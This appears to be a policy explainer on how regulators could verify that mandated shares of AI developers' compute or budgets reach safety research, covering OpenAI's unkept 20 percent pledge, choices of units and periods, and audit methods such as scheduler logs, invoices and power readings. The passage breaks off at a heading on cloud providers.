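# Verifying that mandated shares of AI compute or safety budgets reach their intended use

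## What a mandated share is, and which rules contain one

A mandated share is a fraction of a stated total that a rule requires a company to devote to a stated use. In AI policy, the use is normally safety research, and the total is normally the company's research budget or its compute, the processing capacity it uses to train, test and run AI systems. Such a rule sets a floor, the lowest share that complies. Governments have imposed spending floors on other industries for years, but the idea of applying them to AI developers is recent, and most such rules are still proposals.

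Such a rule is hard to check because the developer keeps the records, outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is computing, and much of the work that might count as safety research also makes models more capable. How serious these difficulties are depends on how developers use their compute and what the rule requires.

### One pool of chips, three uses

Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use their compute mainly for three things. External inference means running finished models for paying customers. Capability research means training stronger models and testing better methods. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm, though people in the field disagree about what it includes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model of regulation around these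 three uses.

All of this runs on the same hardware. Anthropic, in a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. An hour that a chip spends on safety research is an hour in which it neither serves a customer nor advances the frontier. Gan writes the constraint as

x + s + i = 1

where x is the share of compute going to capability research, s the share going to safety research and i the share going to customers. The model's reference case has x at 50 percent, s at 5 percent and i at 45 percent. These are assumptions for a scenario, and no developer's accounts stand behind them.

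As the equation shows, a safety floor alone does not determine which of the other shares shrinks. Raising s from 5 to 25 percent takes 20 points from the other two shares combined. If those points come from the share that serves customers, new capabilities arrive when they would have anyway, but if they come from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly. Two developers could therefore meet the same floor with quite different effects on the pace of AI development, so a legislator who cares about that pace as well as the volume of safety work has to constrain more than one of the three shares.

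### What the enacted laws require

Laws, pledges and proposals that mention a share differ widely in how binding they are. A law binds a developer whether or not it agrees, and an authority can penalise a breach. A voluntary pledge, such as OpenAI's 2023 commitment of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, depends on the company keeping its promise. A proposal, whether a bill before a legislature or an academic article, binds nobody.

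Four enacted laws matter most for frontier developers in the United States and Europe as of December 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure an AI workload. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

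New York's RAISE Act requires a published safety protocol and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a Mondaq article of April 2026. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure but requires third-party evaluation. Legislators removed that requirement from the California and New York bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice calls for a safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks found.

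Unlike these laws, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on September 29, 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

None of the five appears to set a share of compute or money for safety. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU code and commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and found four obligations common to all: to have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. These duties concern what a developer does and discloses, so a company could fulfil them with a large safety staff or a small one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists algorithm registration, content moderation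 and security assessments in China's rules, but no spending requirement. The nearest thing to a compute share in enacted law is probably outside the regulation of developers, in the rules that reserve time on European public supercomputers for particular users.

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* normally requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models, and it lets them submit the summary confidentially. This gives California a regular channel for information about what happens inside these companies, which is relevant to any future mandated share, but the summaries don't have to include how much compute developers devote to each use.

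The federal bills use revenue and spending thresholds to determine which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July 2026, would require transparency reports, incident reports and, for the largest companies, continuing review by licensed verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026; Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A developer counts as "large" if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and as "very large" at $5 billion and $10 billion (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, based on a framework that covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety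 Bill*, 2026). As these sources describe them, neither text specifies what a company must spend its money on. But a regulator applying either threshold would need a defensible figure for a developer's total AI spending, which a mandated share also requires.

### The proposals that would set a share

Press and legal commentary up to December 2026 describes one bill that would mandate a safety share. State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers in California to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The report doesn't give the percentage or make clear whether "research" means money, staff or compute, each of which would require a different kind of count. The bill's status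 is also uncertain. In the headline, Becker is about to introduce it, but in the text he already has. California's legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, so Becker had most likely announced the bill in October without yet filing it. American states have produced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, so another one with a mandated share may have gone unnoticed.

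A second Californian plan would set a maximum share instead of a minimum. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes as not legally binding. One of them would let the state cap the fraction of a company's compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Rob Wiblin, who argues for the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says companies would also report each quarter how they divide their compute. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a narrower duty, to disclose the amount of compute used to automate AI development. Regulators could not tell from that amount alone whether a company had stayed under the cap, because they would also need its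 total compute.

A cap on AI-driven research poses much the same verification problem as a floor on safety research, because companies gain by misclassifying their work, whether to undercount the capped research or to overcount safety research. Wiblin notes that the law would have to define AI research so that companies cannot "relabel their way around" it. It is doubtful that the cap will reach a bill at all. When Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and the power to order shutdowns, but not the cap. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Congress could also act before then. The House package from which the FRONTIER Act comes would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, probably including any state rule about research spending.

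The two best-known figures for a share come from outside government. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, in *Science* in 2024, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This is a share of money, and including "ethical use" means that more than safety research, as defined above, would count toward it.

The other proposal, which concerns compute, is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It suggests that at least 70 percent of a developer's compute go to external inference and at least 25 percent to safety research whose code and results the developer publishes, or to outside safety nonprofits as a donation. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Both minimums are examples, introduced with "e.g." The group would start with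 a safety floor of around 5 percent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. It describes the document as a week's brainstorming that it hopes to improve on.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how hard the two floors together would bite. In it the pace of capability research, relative to the reference case at the same date and the same level of capability, is

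m = (x / x₀)^ε

where x₀ is the reference share and ε says how strongly the pace responds to compute. With Gan's values of 50 percent for x₀ and one half for ε, cutting capability research to 5 percent of compute gives m = √0.1, or about 32 percent of the former pace. A tenfold cut in compute thus produces roughly a threefold slowdown. The result leans heavily on ε, which is another assumption.

### Why a share, and what speaks against it

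Those who favour a mandated share give several reasons, which support different rules. One argument for a safety floor is that some safety research needs a great deal of compute, either for experiments before a model is run or for monitoring it while it runs. This research competes for compute with uses that bring in revenue or a lead over rivals. Another aim is to slow the development of more dangerous systems without shutting the companies down. The main tool for this is an inference floor, which keeps chips away from capability research while the company goes on earning from the models it already has. The AI Futures Project points out that an inference floor of 100 percent would amount to a pause.

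A mandated share also leaves less to judgement. A regulator could instead order companies to keep the risk of catastrophe below some limit, which the AI Futures Project considers the better regime if carried out well. But such a limit depends on an assessor's opinion. Companies will press the assessor to find their systems safe, and a hostile government could use the assessment against a firm it dislikes. A share applies to every company alike, and a bribe to overlook misspent compute is easier to expose than a biased opinion about risk. This argument holds only to the extent that someone can verify the share each company used as required.

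Gan models a scenario in which unrestricted development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, lowers the chance to 51 percent. The 75 percent figure is an input based on Gan's judgement, so the result shows what follows from pessimistic premises and is not independent evidence for them. The more useful finding for a legislator is that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm in the model, unless safety work also advances capability.

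The main objection to a share concerns that exception, because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. The AI Futures Project, which wants the floor, acknowledges this. It expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and companies to know far more about the mixture than any regulator. One problem is relabelling, in which a company takes work it would have done anyway and books it as safety research. Another is spillover, which would remain even if every company were honest, because sincere safety work can yield methods that make models more capable. When the AI Futures Project estimates what its floors would achieve, it assumes that the safety compute yields as much capability progress as an extra 5 percent of compute spent directly on capability research, which equals the entire allowance for capability research. Using 10 percent instead of 5 in the formula above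 raises the pace from 32 to about 45 percent of the reference. The group proposes enforcing publication of the work, so that a company that did capability research under the safety heading would be paying to help its competitors.

Another criticism of mandated shares would apply even with better accounting. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant share slows development mainly at lower levels of capability, whereas extra time is most valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. A company can meet the required minimum and still use the rest for a reckless training programme.

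### What a regulator would have to establish

Any of these rules, if enacted, would need the same steps. The law has to define which compute or spending counts toward the total. Someone has to count that total over a fixed period. The developer or an auditor has to classify each piece of work as qualifying or not, and the developer then reports the resulting fraction. Finally, someone the developer does not control has to test the report against the underlying records. California has begun to prepare for this last step with two auditing laws, which Random Lengths News describes in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

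Errors along the chain compound. Suppose a developer under a 25 percent floor reports that 25,000 of its 100,000 AI chips worked on safety throughout a quarter, so by its own figures it complies exactly. If it left out 20,000 chips that it rents from a cloud provider and uses for training, the true share is just under 21 percent. If a fifth of the reported safety work was also mislabeled capability research, the share falls below 17 percent. An auditor who checked only the division would find neither error. She would need contracts and invoices from outside the developer's own system to find the rented chips, and evidence of what the jobs on the reported safety chips were for to find the mislabeled research.

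## Choosing the total, the unit and the period

Written as a formula, a mandated share is:

share = qualifying use / counted total

The qualifying use is the work that counts toward the share, and the counted total is all the compute or spending from which the share is taken. Both figures have to cover the same companies over the same period, in the same unit. Each of these choices can change the share even if every chip keeps doing the same work. A developer that runs safety research on 10,000 of its 50,000 chips has a share of 20 percent. If half of the 50,000 chips serve customers, a rule that includes only research compute in the total would put the share at 40 percent. If a sister company trains the developer's next model on another 30,000 chips, a rule that counts all the group's chips would put the share at 12.5 percent.

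OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and left most of these choices open.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

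OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, within days of both leaders' departure. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the July 2023 compute, citing half a dozen people who knew its work. The team drew instead on OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. It could request extra chips between quarterly rounds, but executives routinely refused. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Two former employees have supported the gist of the account under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had quit after struggling to get the resources they needed.

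One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the compute that OpenAI had secured in July 2023 is 100 units, 20 percent each year gives safety 20 units throughout, or 80 unit-years by July 2027. Five percent a year gives it 5 units throughout, or 20 unit-years, a quarter as much. Leaving the bulk to the fourth year also adds up to 20 unit-years, but then nobody can establish a breach before July 2027. Kahn's account is good evidence that the team never had 20 units. It is harder to say whether the team had 5, because his sources gave no figure for what it received.

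In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would keep the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman posted much the same on social media.

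The 2023 announcement only partly supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was probably never meant for the Superalignment team alone. But it also described the effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If that existing work now counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

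Descriptions of the promise also tended to omit the words "secured to date". The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", Altman wrote of "the computing resources", and Quartz had earlier described the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI's letter did keep the past tense, "had secured". None of these exchanges established how much compute the company had in July 2023 or how much has gone to safety since, and both numbers are needed to check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

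### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which is a fixed amount. Without those three words, the promise would cover a fifth of a fleet that keeps growing. If a hypothetical fleet had 100 units at the time of the promise and doubled every six months, the fixed amount would still be 20 units a year later, while a fifth of the fleet would be 80.

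| Time | Fleet | Fixed 20 units, as a share | Units needed for a 20 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After 1 year | 400 | 5% | 80 |
| After 2 years | 1,600 | 1.25% | 320 |
| After 3 years | 6,400 | 0.31% | 1,280 |
| After 4 years | 25,600 | 0.08% | 5,120 |

Over the four years as a whole, the fixed 20 units supply about 0.4 percent of the fleet's compute, if it grows smoothly.

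Doubling every six months is fast, but Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown at that rate. It reached $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion spent in the same quarter of 2025, according to the company filing that Gan uses. Gan treats this as a fast case and points out that spending is not physical compute. OpenAI told investors in 2026 that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, triple the year before, and expected roughly 30 by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* If OpenAI reaches 30 gigawatts, a block of chips equal to a fifth of its 2025 capacity would be about 1.3 percent of its 2030 capacity. That figure is a plan, though, and it comes from a memo in which OpenAI argued that it had outpaced Anthropic.

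Growth can also dilute a floor set as a share, if the share is taken from an earlier period's total. A regulator might prefer to use last year's total, because it is final when the year begins and the company can plan around it. In the invented fleet, however, 20 percent of last year's compute is only 5 percent of this year's. If the floor is instead 20 percent of the previous quarter's compute, it is about 14 percent of the current quarter's.

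The one advantage of a fixed amount is that an auditor needs to inventory the fleet only once. A legislator who values that could state the amount directly in units of compute and write a schedule of increases into the law.

### Which compute goes into the total

Anthropic has published a share of a narrower total. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, offers compute allocation as one of three measurements for the public to follow. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This total excludes chips that serve customers. If a company puts half its compute into research, 6 percent of research compute is 3 percent of all its compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over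 25% of its research and development*, described the measurement as a share of Anthropic's "computing resources", which a reader could easily take to mean all of its chips.

An overhead is another ratio, measured against the compute a job needs without the added work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent compute overhead (reported in Constantin, 2026). If a job needs 100 units without monitoring and 120 with it, monitoring makes up 17 percent of that job's compute. Monitoring's share of the whole fleet's compute is lower still if other jobs run unmonitored. The overhead figure would not show that OpenAI had kept its 2023 pledge.

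A legal floor based on research compute usefully compares safety work directly with capability work, but it shrinks whenever a company moves chips from research to serving customers. Gan cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A floor of 25 percent of research compute would therefore have fallen from roughly 19 percent of the company's total to 12.5 percent. Basing the share on all compute avoids this, but a company would then owe more safety research whenever it added chips to serve new customers, even if it trained nothing new.

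The boundary of research compute is also unclear. Gan can separate Anthropic's compute for paying customers from the rest, but the rest includes free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. A rule based on research compute would have to specify whether either of those uses counts as research.

Companies can keep compute out of the total by how they organise their work. A rule that names one legal entity misses training that the parent company has moved to an affiliate. If a contractor produces training data on its own machines, the compute it uses need not appear in the developer's records, because the developer buys only the finished data. When a developer rents chips, it and the cloud provider might each assume that the other is reporting them. If the provider also builds frontier models, both might report them.

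Assigning each chip to whoever decides what runs on it would settle most of these cases. Contractors would need an extra provision, perhaps one that counts the compute they use mainly for the developer's models. The total can also be too broad. A conglomerate that runs search and advertising on the same kinds of chip would owe safety compute for those services too, unless the law limits the total to compute used to develop and run general-purpose models.

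The AI Futures Project would count donations toward its floor, so the reported share also depends on whether the total includes them. A company that gives away 25 of its 100 units has reached 25 percent, but it would report 33 percent if it left the donated units out of its total.

### Dollars, accelerator-hours and FLOP

Even with an agreed fleet, the share depends on the unit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 old chips and 10,000 new ones. An old chip costs $1 an hour, while a new one costs $3 and does six times as much arithmetic (these are invented numbers). The developer gives 5,000 of the old chips to safety research. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour, so in each hour the count is:

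| Unit | Safety research | Whole fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25% |
| Dollars | 5,000 | 40,000 | 12.5% |
| FLOP, taking an old chip's hourly output as 1 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 7.1% |

If the developer had handed over 5,000 new chips instead, the shares would be 25, 37.5 and 43 percent. A floor set in accelerator-hours therefore gives companies a reason to assign their oldest chips to safety researchers. Some of that research may run well on old chips, but a legislator who meant to secure a quarter of the company's computing power would get much less.

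Companies already keep audited accounts in dollars, which is an advantage of using them as the unit. Dollars are also the only one of the three units that can include salaries, so a share of a research budget, such as the one Bengio and co-authors proposed, has to be measured in them. But prices depend on the contract, and two developers may pay quite different amounts for the same chip. The share also depends on accounting choices. A company that buys chips for $4 billion and uses them for four years could count the whole cost in the first year or $1 billion in each year. If it spends $200 million a year on safety, that equals 5 percent of the first year's chip costs under the first method and 20 percent under the second.

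FLOP come closest to measuring the computing done, but the term can mean either the arithmetic a chip could do at its rated speed or the arithmetic it actually did. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, which also depends on the precision of the numbers. The most workable unit for a compute rule is probably the accelerator-hour weighted by rated speed at a stated precision. The regulator would publish a weight for each type of chip, here 1 for the old and 6 for the new, and the developer would report 7.1 percent. These weights would ignore differences in memory and networking, which matter more than raw speed for some work.

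### Reserved or used, by the month or by the year

A chip reserved for a team all quarter may run for only part of that time. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips reserves 2,500 for safety research, where they run 40 percent of the time, while the other 7,500 run 90 percent of the time. The safety share is 25 percent by reservation but 13 percent by running time. Counting reservations lets a company include chips that nobody uses. Counting running time rewards pointless jobs that keep chips busy, and it penalises research that needs many chips for a few days and then none while people study the results. According to Kahn, the researchers at OpenAI had experiments in mind but couldn't get the chips, a shortfall that either count would have exposed.

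The same ambiguity affects the total. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it deploys the hardware, and it warns investors that it may end up with leased infrastructure that does not suit its needs, according to the filing Gan quotes. In 2023 OpenAI did not specify whether chips count as "secured" when the company signs the contract, when they arrive, or when they first run a job.

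The length of the period matters most when the fleet is growing. Over four quarters, the doubling fleet has 100, 141, 200 and 283 units of compute, and safety research gets 32 units each quarter. The quarterly shares are 32, 23, 16 and 11 percent. Their average is 20.5 percent, but safety research gets 17.7 percent of the year's total compute. Under a 20 percent floor, this company passes if the regulator averages the quarterly shares and fails if the regulator pools the compute. If each quarter has to comply by itself, the company fails in the last two.

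Monthly tests would catch such a decline sooner, but a large training run can occupy most of a fleet for weeks, and a strict monthly floor would force the company to interrupt it or keep other chips in reserve. An annual test leaves room for such runs, and also lets the company choose when in the year the safety work happens. Anthropic's sample week is far shorter than a month or a year, and nobody outside the company can tell how typical it was. A quarterly test seems a fair compromise, and it would match the existing budget cycle at OpenAI, at least.

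### A clause that someone could check

A legislator who wanted a 20 percent compute floor might write something like this:

> In each calendar quarter, the developer and all entities under common control with it must use for qualifying safety research at least 20 percent of the speed-weighted accelerator-hours available to them in that quarter on chips they own, lease or rent for developing or running general-purpose AI models.

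The wording counts the time chips run for safety research but the time they are available for the total, so leaving chips idle never raises the company's reported share. The developer that left its 2,500 reserved chips idle for most of the quarter would report 10 percent if all its chips had the same weight. This rule is strict, and a legislator might soften it with an allowance for maintenance.

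To make the clause checkable, the law would also have to contain:

- a table of chip weights, with a date on which the regulator updates it;
- the moment at which a newly delivered chip enters the total;
- rules for contractors' machines, donated compute, and chips that two regulated companies share;
- a duty to report both raw figures as well as the percentage, and to keep the records behind them for a stated number of years;
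- a rule on whether a company can make up a shortfall in the next quarter, and on the penalty if it doesn't;
- a definition of qualifying safety research precise enough that two auditors who look at the same job would usually classify it the same way.

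## Counting the compute and the money

Under the sample clause, a developer would report to the regulator each quarter how many weighted accelerator-hours safety research used and how many were available on all its chips. Most of the raw data already exists in the logs of the scheduler, the software that a company with tens of thousands of chips needs to decide which job runs where.

### From a job to a number

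Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 512 chips. She submits a job to the scheduler, stating the type and number of chips she needs and the code of the project that the job belongs to. The job waits in a queue until enough chips are free. When it finishes, 60 hours after it started, the log contains her name, the project code, the chips and the start and end times. The ledger entry is a multiplication:

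512 chips × 60 hours = 30,720 accelerator-hours

If the job uses the newer chips from the earlier example, which have a weight of 6, it adds 184,320 weighted hours to the use assigned to its project code.

A rule written in FLOP needs another step:

C = N × t × R × U

The compute a job uses is C = N × t × R × U, where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of chips, t is the running time in seconds, R is the rated speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation rate, the fraction of the rated speed that the job achieved. A job that runs on 512 chips for 216,000 seconds (60 hours), with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation rate of 40 percent, uses 512 × 216,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

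U is the least certain term. N and t come from the log, and the manufacturer publishes R, but utilisation varies from job to job and a company may measure it carefully only for its largest runs. For language model training, a second method avoids U by estimating the arithmetic as roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. If the job trained a model of 20 billion parameters on 369 billion tokens, this also gives 4.4 × 10^22. If the training records show only 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.6 × 10^22, so either the utilisation figure was too high or the chips spent part of the 60 hours on something else.

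The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models describe both methods. A provider may use any method that, in its best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. That is accurate enough for the Commission's purpose, which is to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Few models will be so close to a threshold that a 30 percent error would change the result.

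A share is more sensitive to measurement error. If a developer reports 20 units of safety compute and 80 units of everything else, each accurate to within 30 percent, the true safety share could be anywhere from 12 percent (if the safety figure is too high and the other too low) to 32 percent (if the errors are reversed). Errors that affect both figures in the same proportion cancel out, so using a single wrong utilisation rate for the whole company doesn't change the share. But a developer that assumes too high a rate for safety jobs and too low a rate for the rest will overstate its safety share. Speed-weighted accelerator-hours avoid this problem because they don't use a utilisation rate, and the FLOP estimate can then serve as a check on individual jobs.

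The Commission's method is also limited to the training of particular models, which may be a small part of a developer's work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and models it never released, rather than for the final training runs of released models. A developer could therefore carefully estimate the compute used to train every model it sells without accounting for most of its research compute.

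### Making the ledger add up

An auditor can test whether the log is complete without knowing what any job was for. In a quarter of 91 days, 50,000 chips provide 109.2 million accelerator-hours. The log should record each of those hours as a job, idle time or maintenance. If it shows 85 million hours of jobs, 14 million idle and 6 million in maintenance, 4.2 million hours are missing. That is equivalent to more than 1,900 chips running unrecorded work for the whole quarter.

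Assigning each hour to the right project is harder. The scheduler measures how long a job ran, but a person enters the project code, and researchers in a hurry tend to reuse the last one. Interrupted jobs also need a rule for counting. If a hardware fault kills a 60-hour job after 50 hours and the researcher restarts it from the beginning, the job uses 110 hours in total. Counting all 110 seems right, since the chips weren't available to anyone else, but the developer has to treat failed capability runs the same way. If a team reserves a block of chips and then runs smaller jobs inside it, the log may contain both the reservation and the jobs, and adding up every entry would count those hours twice.

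The largest gap is probably shared inference. Much safety research consists of asking a finished model questions and studying its answers, often through the same service that customers use. The scheduler records all of this as one large, continuous job, "serve the model", so the developer has to meter requests and divide the chips accordingly. If safety researchers account for 10 percent of the tokens on a cluster of 1,000 chips, the simplest method is to credit them with 100 chips. But a model normally needs more chip time to write a token than to read one, so a plain token count would give too much credit to a safety monitor that reads long transcripts and answers "fine" or "suspicious". The law, or the regulator's guidance, would need separate weights for tokens read and tokens written.

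### Reserved time on Europe's supercomputers

Public computing centres have long kept such ledgers, and some in the EU must show that reserved time went to its intended users. EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. Council Regulation 2021/1173, as adopted in 2021, gives the EU access time on each machine in proportion to its contribution to the purchase price, up to half on the most powerful ones. Companies can buy some of that time at market prices for commercial work, up to a total of 20 percent of the EU's access time.

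The centres count compute in node-hours, a node being one server, usually with several chips. Suppose a machine offers 25 million node-hours a year after maintenance, and half are reserved for the EU. The EU's share is 12.5 million, of which commercial users may have at most 2.5 million. The EU awards its entire share to research projects, but they use only 9 million, while national users run 11 million of their 12.5 million. The EU projects were awarded 50 percent of the available node-hours and used 36 percent, which was 45 percent of all the node-hours used. The regulation allocates access, so the 50 percent is the natural test of whether the host centre met its obligation, though it doesn't measure whether the research got done. Projects may leave hours unused because they start late or their code runs poorly on the machine, so a centre that wants to keep its nodes busy may award more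 hours than it has.

The regulation also requires the agreement with each host centre to include certified audit procedures covering operating costs and users' access time. The centre reports on access time every year to EuroHPC's governing board. A mandated share for AI developers could use the same checks almost unchanged.

EuroHPC's task is easier than a safety regulator's would be, though. Its reserved share depends mainly on who the user is, which the project's award establishes before the first job runs. Research groups apply with a description of the work, and outside reviewers decide how many hours it gets. The host centre has little to gain from misclassifying a project. But an AI developer creates its own project codes, assigns them to its own staff and faces the penalty if the total is too low. A regulator could borrow part of the European procedure by making developers register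 each safety project, with a short description, before it uses any compute. That wouldn't prevent false descriptions, but it would stop a company that had missed its target from relabelling past work as safety projects.

### Looking for chips outside the ledger

Outside checks should prioritise finding hardware that the developer hasn't declared, because a ledger can balance even if it omits an entire data centre.

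An auditor would naturally start with invoices, but there can be many of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which reports on the S-1 registration statement Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing, lists contracts with eight named suppliers: Amazon, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. The chips come in four families, and Anthropic doesn't break down its capacity by chip type or by gigawatts. Its stated minimum purchase commitments, about $265.6 billion at the end of June, exclude equipment leases. The lease with Broadcom alone is worth about $161 billion in rent, so an auditor who added up only the purchase contracts would miss one of the largest blocks of chips.

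One supplier's books can also understate a company's total spending on compute. The writer Ed Zitron put Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, as quoted in OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. That figure is unconfirmed and excludes spending on Google's cloud. Anthropic's own accounts imply that it spent about $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in those months. If both numbers are right and cover the same kinds of cost, Amazon's invoices would have covered about three fifths of the total.

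If the seller also publishes accounts, an auditor can compare the two sides of a deal. According to SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. By the autumn, Tom's Hardware put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, based on its reading of Anthropic's filing. The companies probably enlarged the deal in between. An auditor who compared the old contract with a new ledger would find a discrepancy of nearly $2 billion a month, so she needs every amendment and its date.

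Suppliers aren't always independent of the developers they bill. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, 2026). OpenAI has depended heavily on one supplier. Its 2025 financial statement, made public through Zitron's reporting, shows close to half of its $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. None of this suggests that anyone has falsified an invoice, and suppliers have their own auditors. But a regulator should probably get invoices directly from the supplier, under a legal duty to provide them, instead of accepting copies from the developer.

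An invoice also shows what a company paid for, which may differ from what it used. Anthropic, for example, owes Amazon and Google minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Counting paid-for capacity is harmless, and even convenient, if the total is based on available chips, but it would overstate the compute if the total were based on running time.

Chips that a developer owns come with no monthly bill, so the auditor uses an inventory to count them. The developer lists serial numbers and locations, and the auditor compares the list with the manufacturer's delivery records and visits a sample of the racks. She should trace some entries from the list to the racks, to catch entries for hardware that doesn't exist, and some chips from the racks back to the list, to catch undeclared hardware. Undeclared hardware is the more likely fraud when the rule sets a minimum share.

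Electricity provides a cruder estimate that the developer would find hard to fake. Dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips:

number of chips ≈ P / (k × p)

A site has room for about P/(kp) busy chips, where P is the power the site draws, k is an allowance for cooling and other losses, and p is the power of one chip together with its share of the server and network. If a site draws 100 megawatts, k is 1.25 and p is 1.6 kilowatts, it has room for about 50,000 busy chips. A developer that declared 35,000 would be expected to draw 70 megawatts and would have to explain the other 30. The estimate depends on how hard the chips are working, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. With an uncertainty of 15 percent, the site could hold between about 43,000 and 59,000 busy chips. Power readings can therefore reveal an undeclared hall of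 chips but not a single undeclared rack, and they work poorly where several companies share a building.

### What a cloud provider can see

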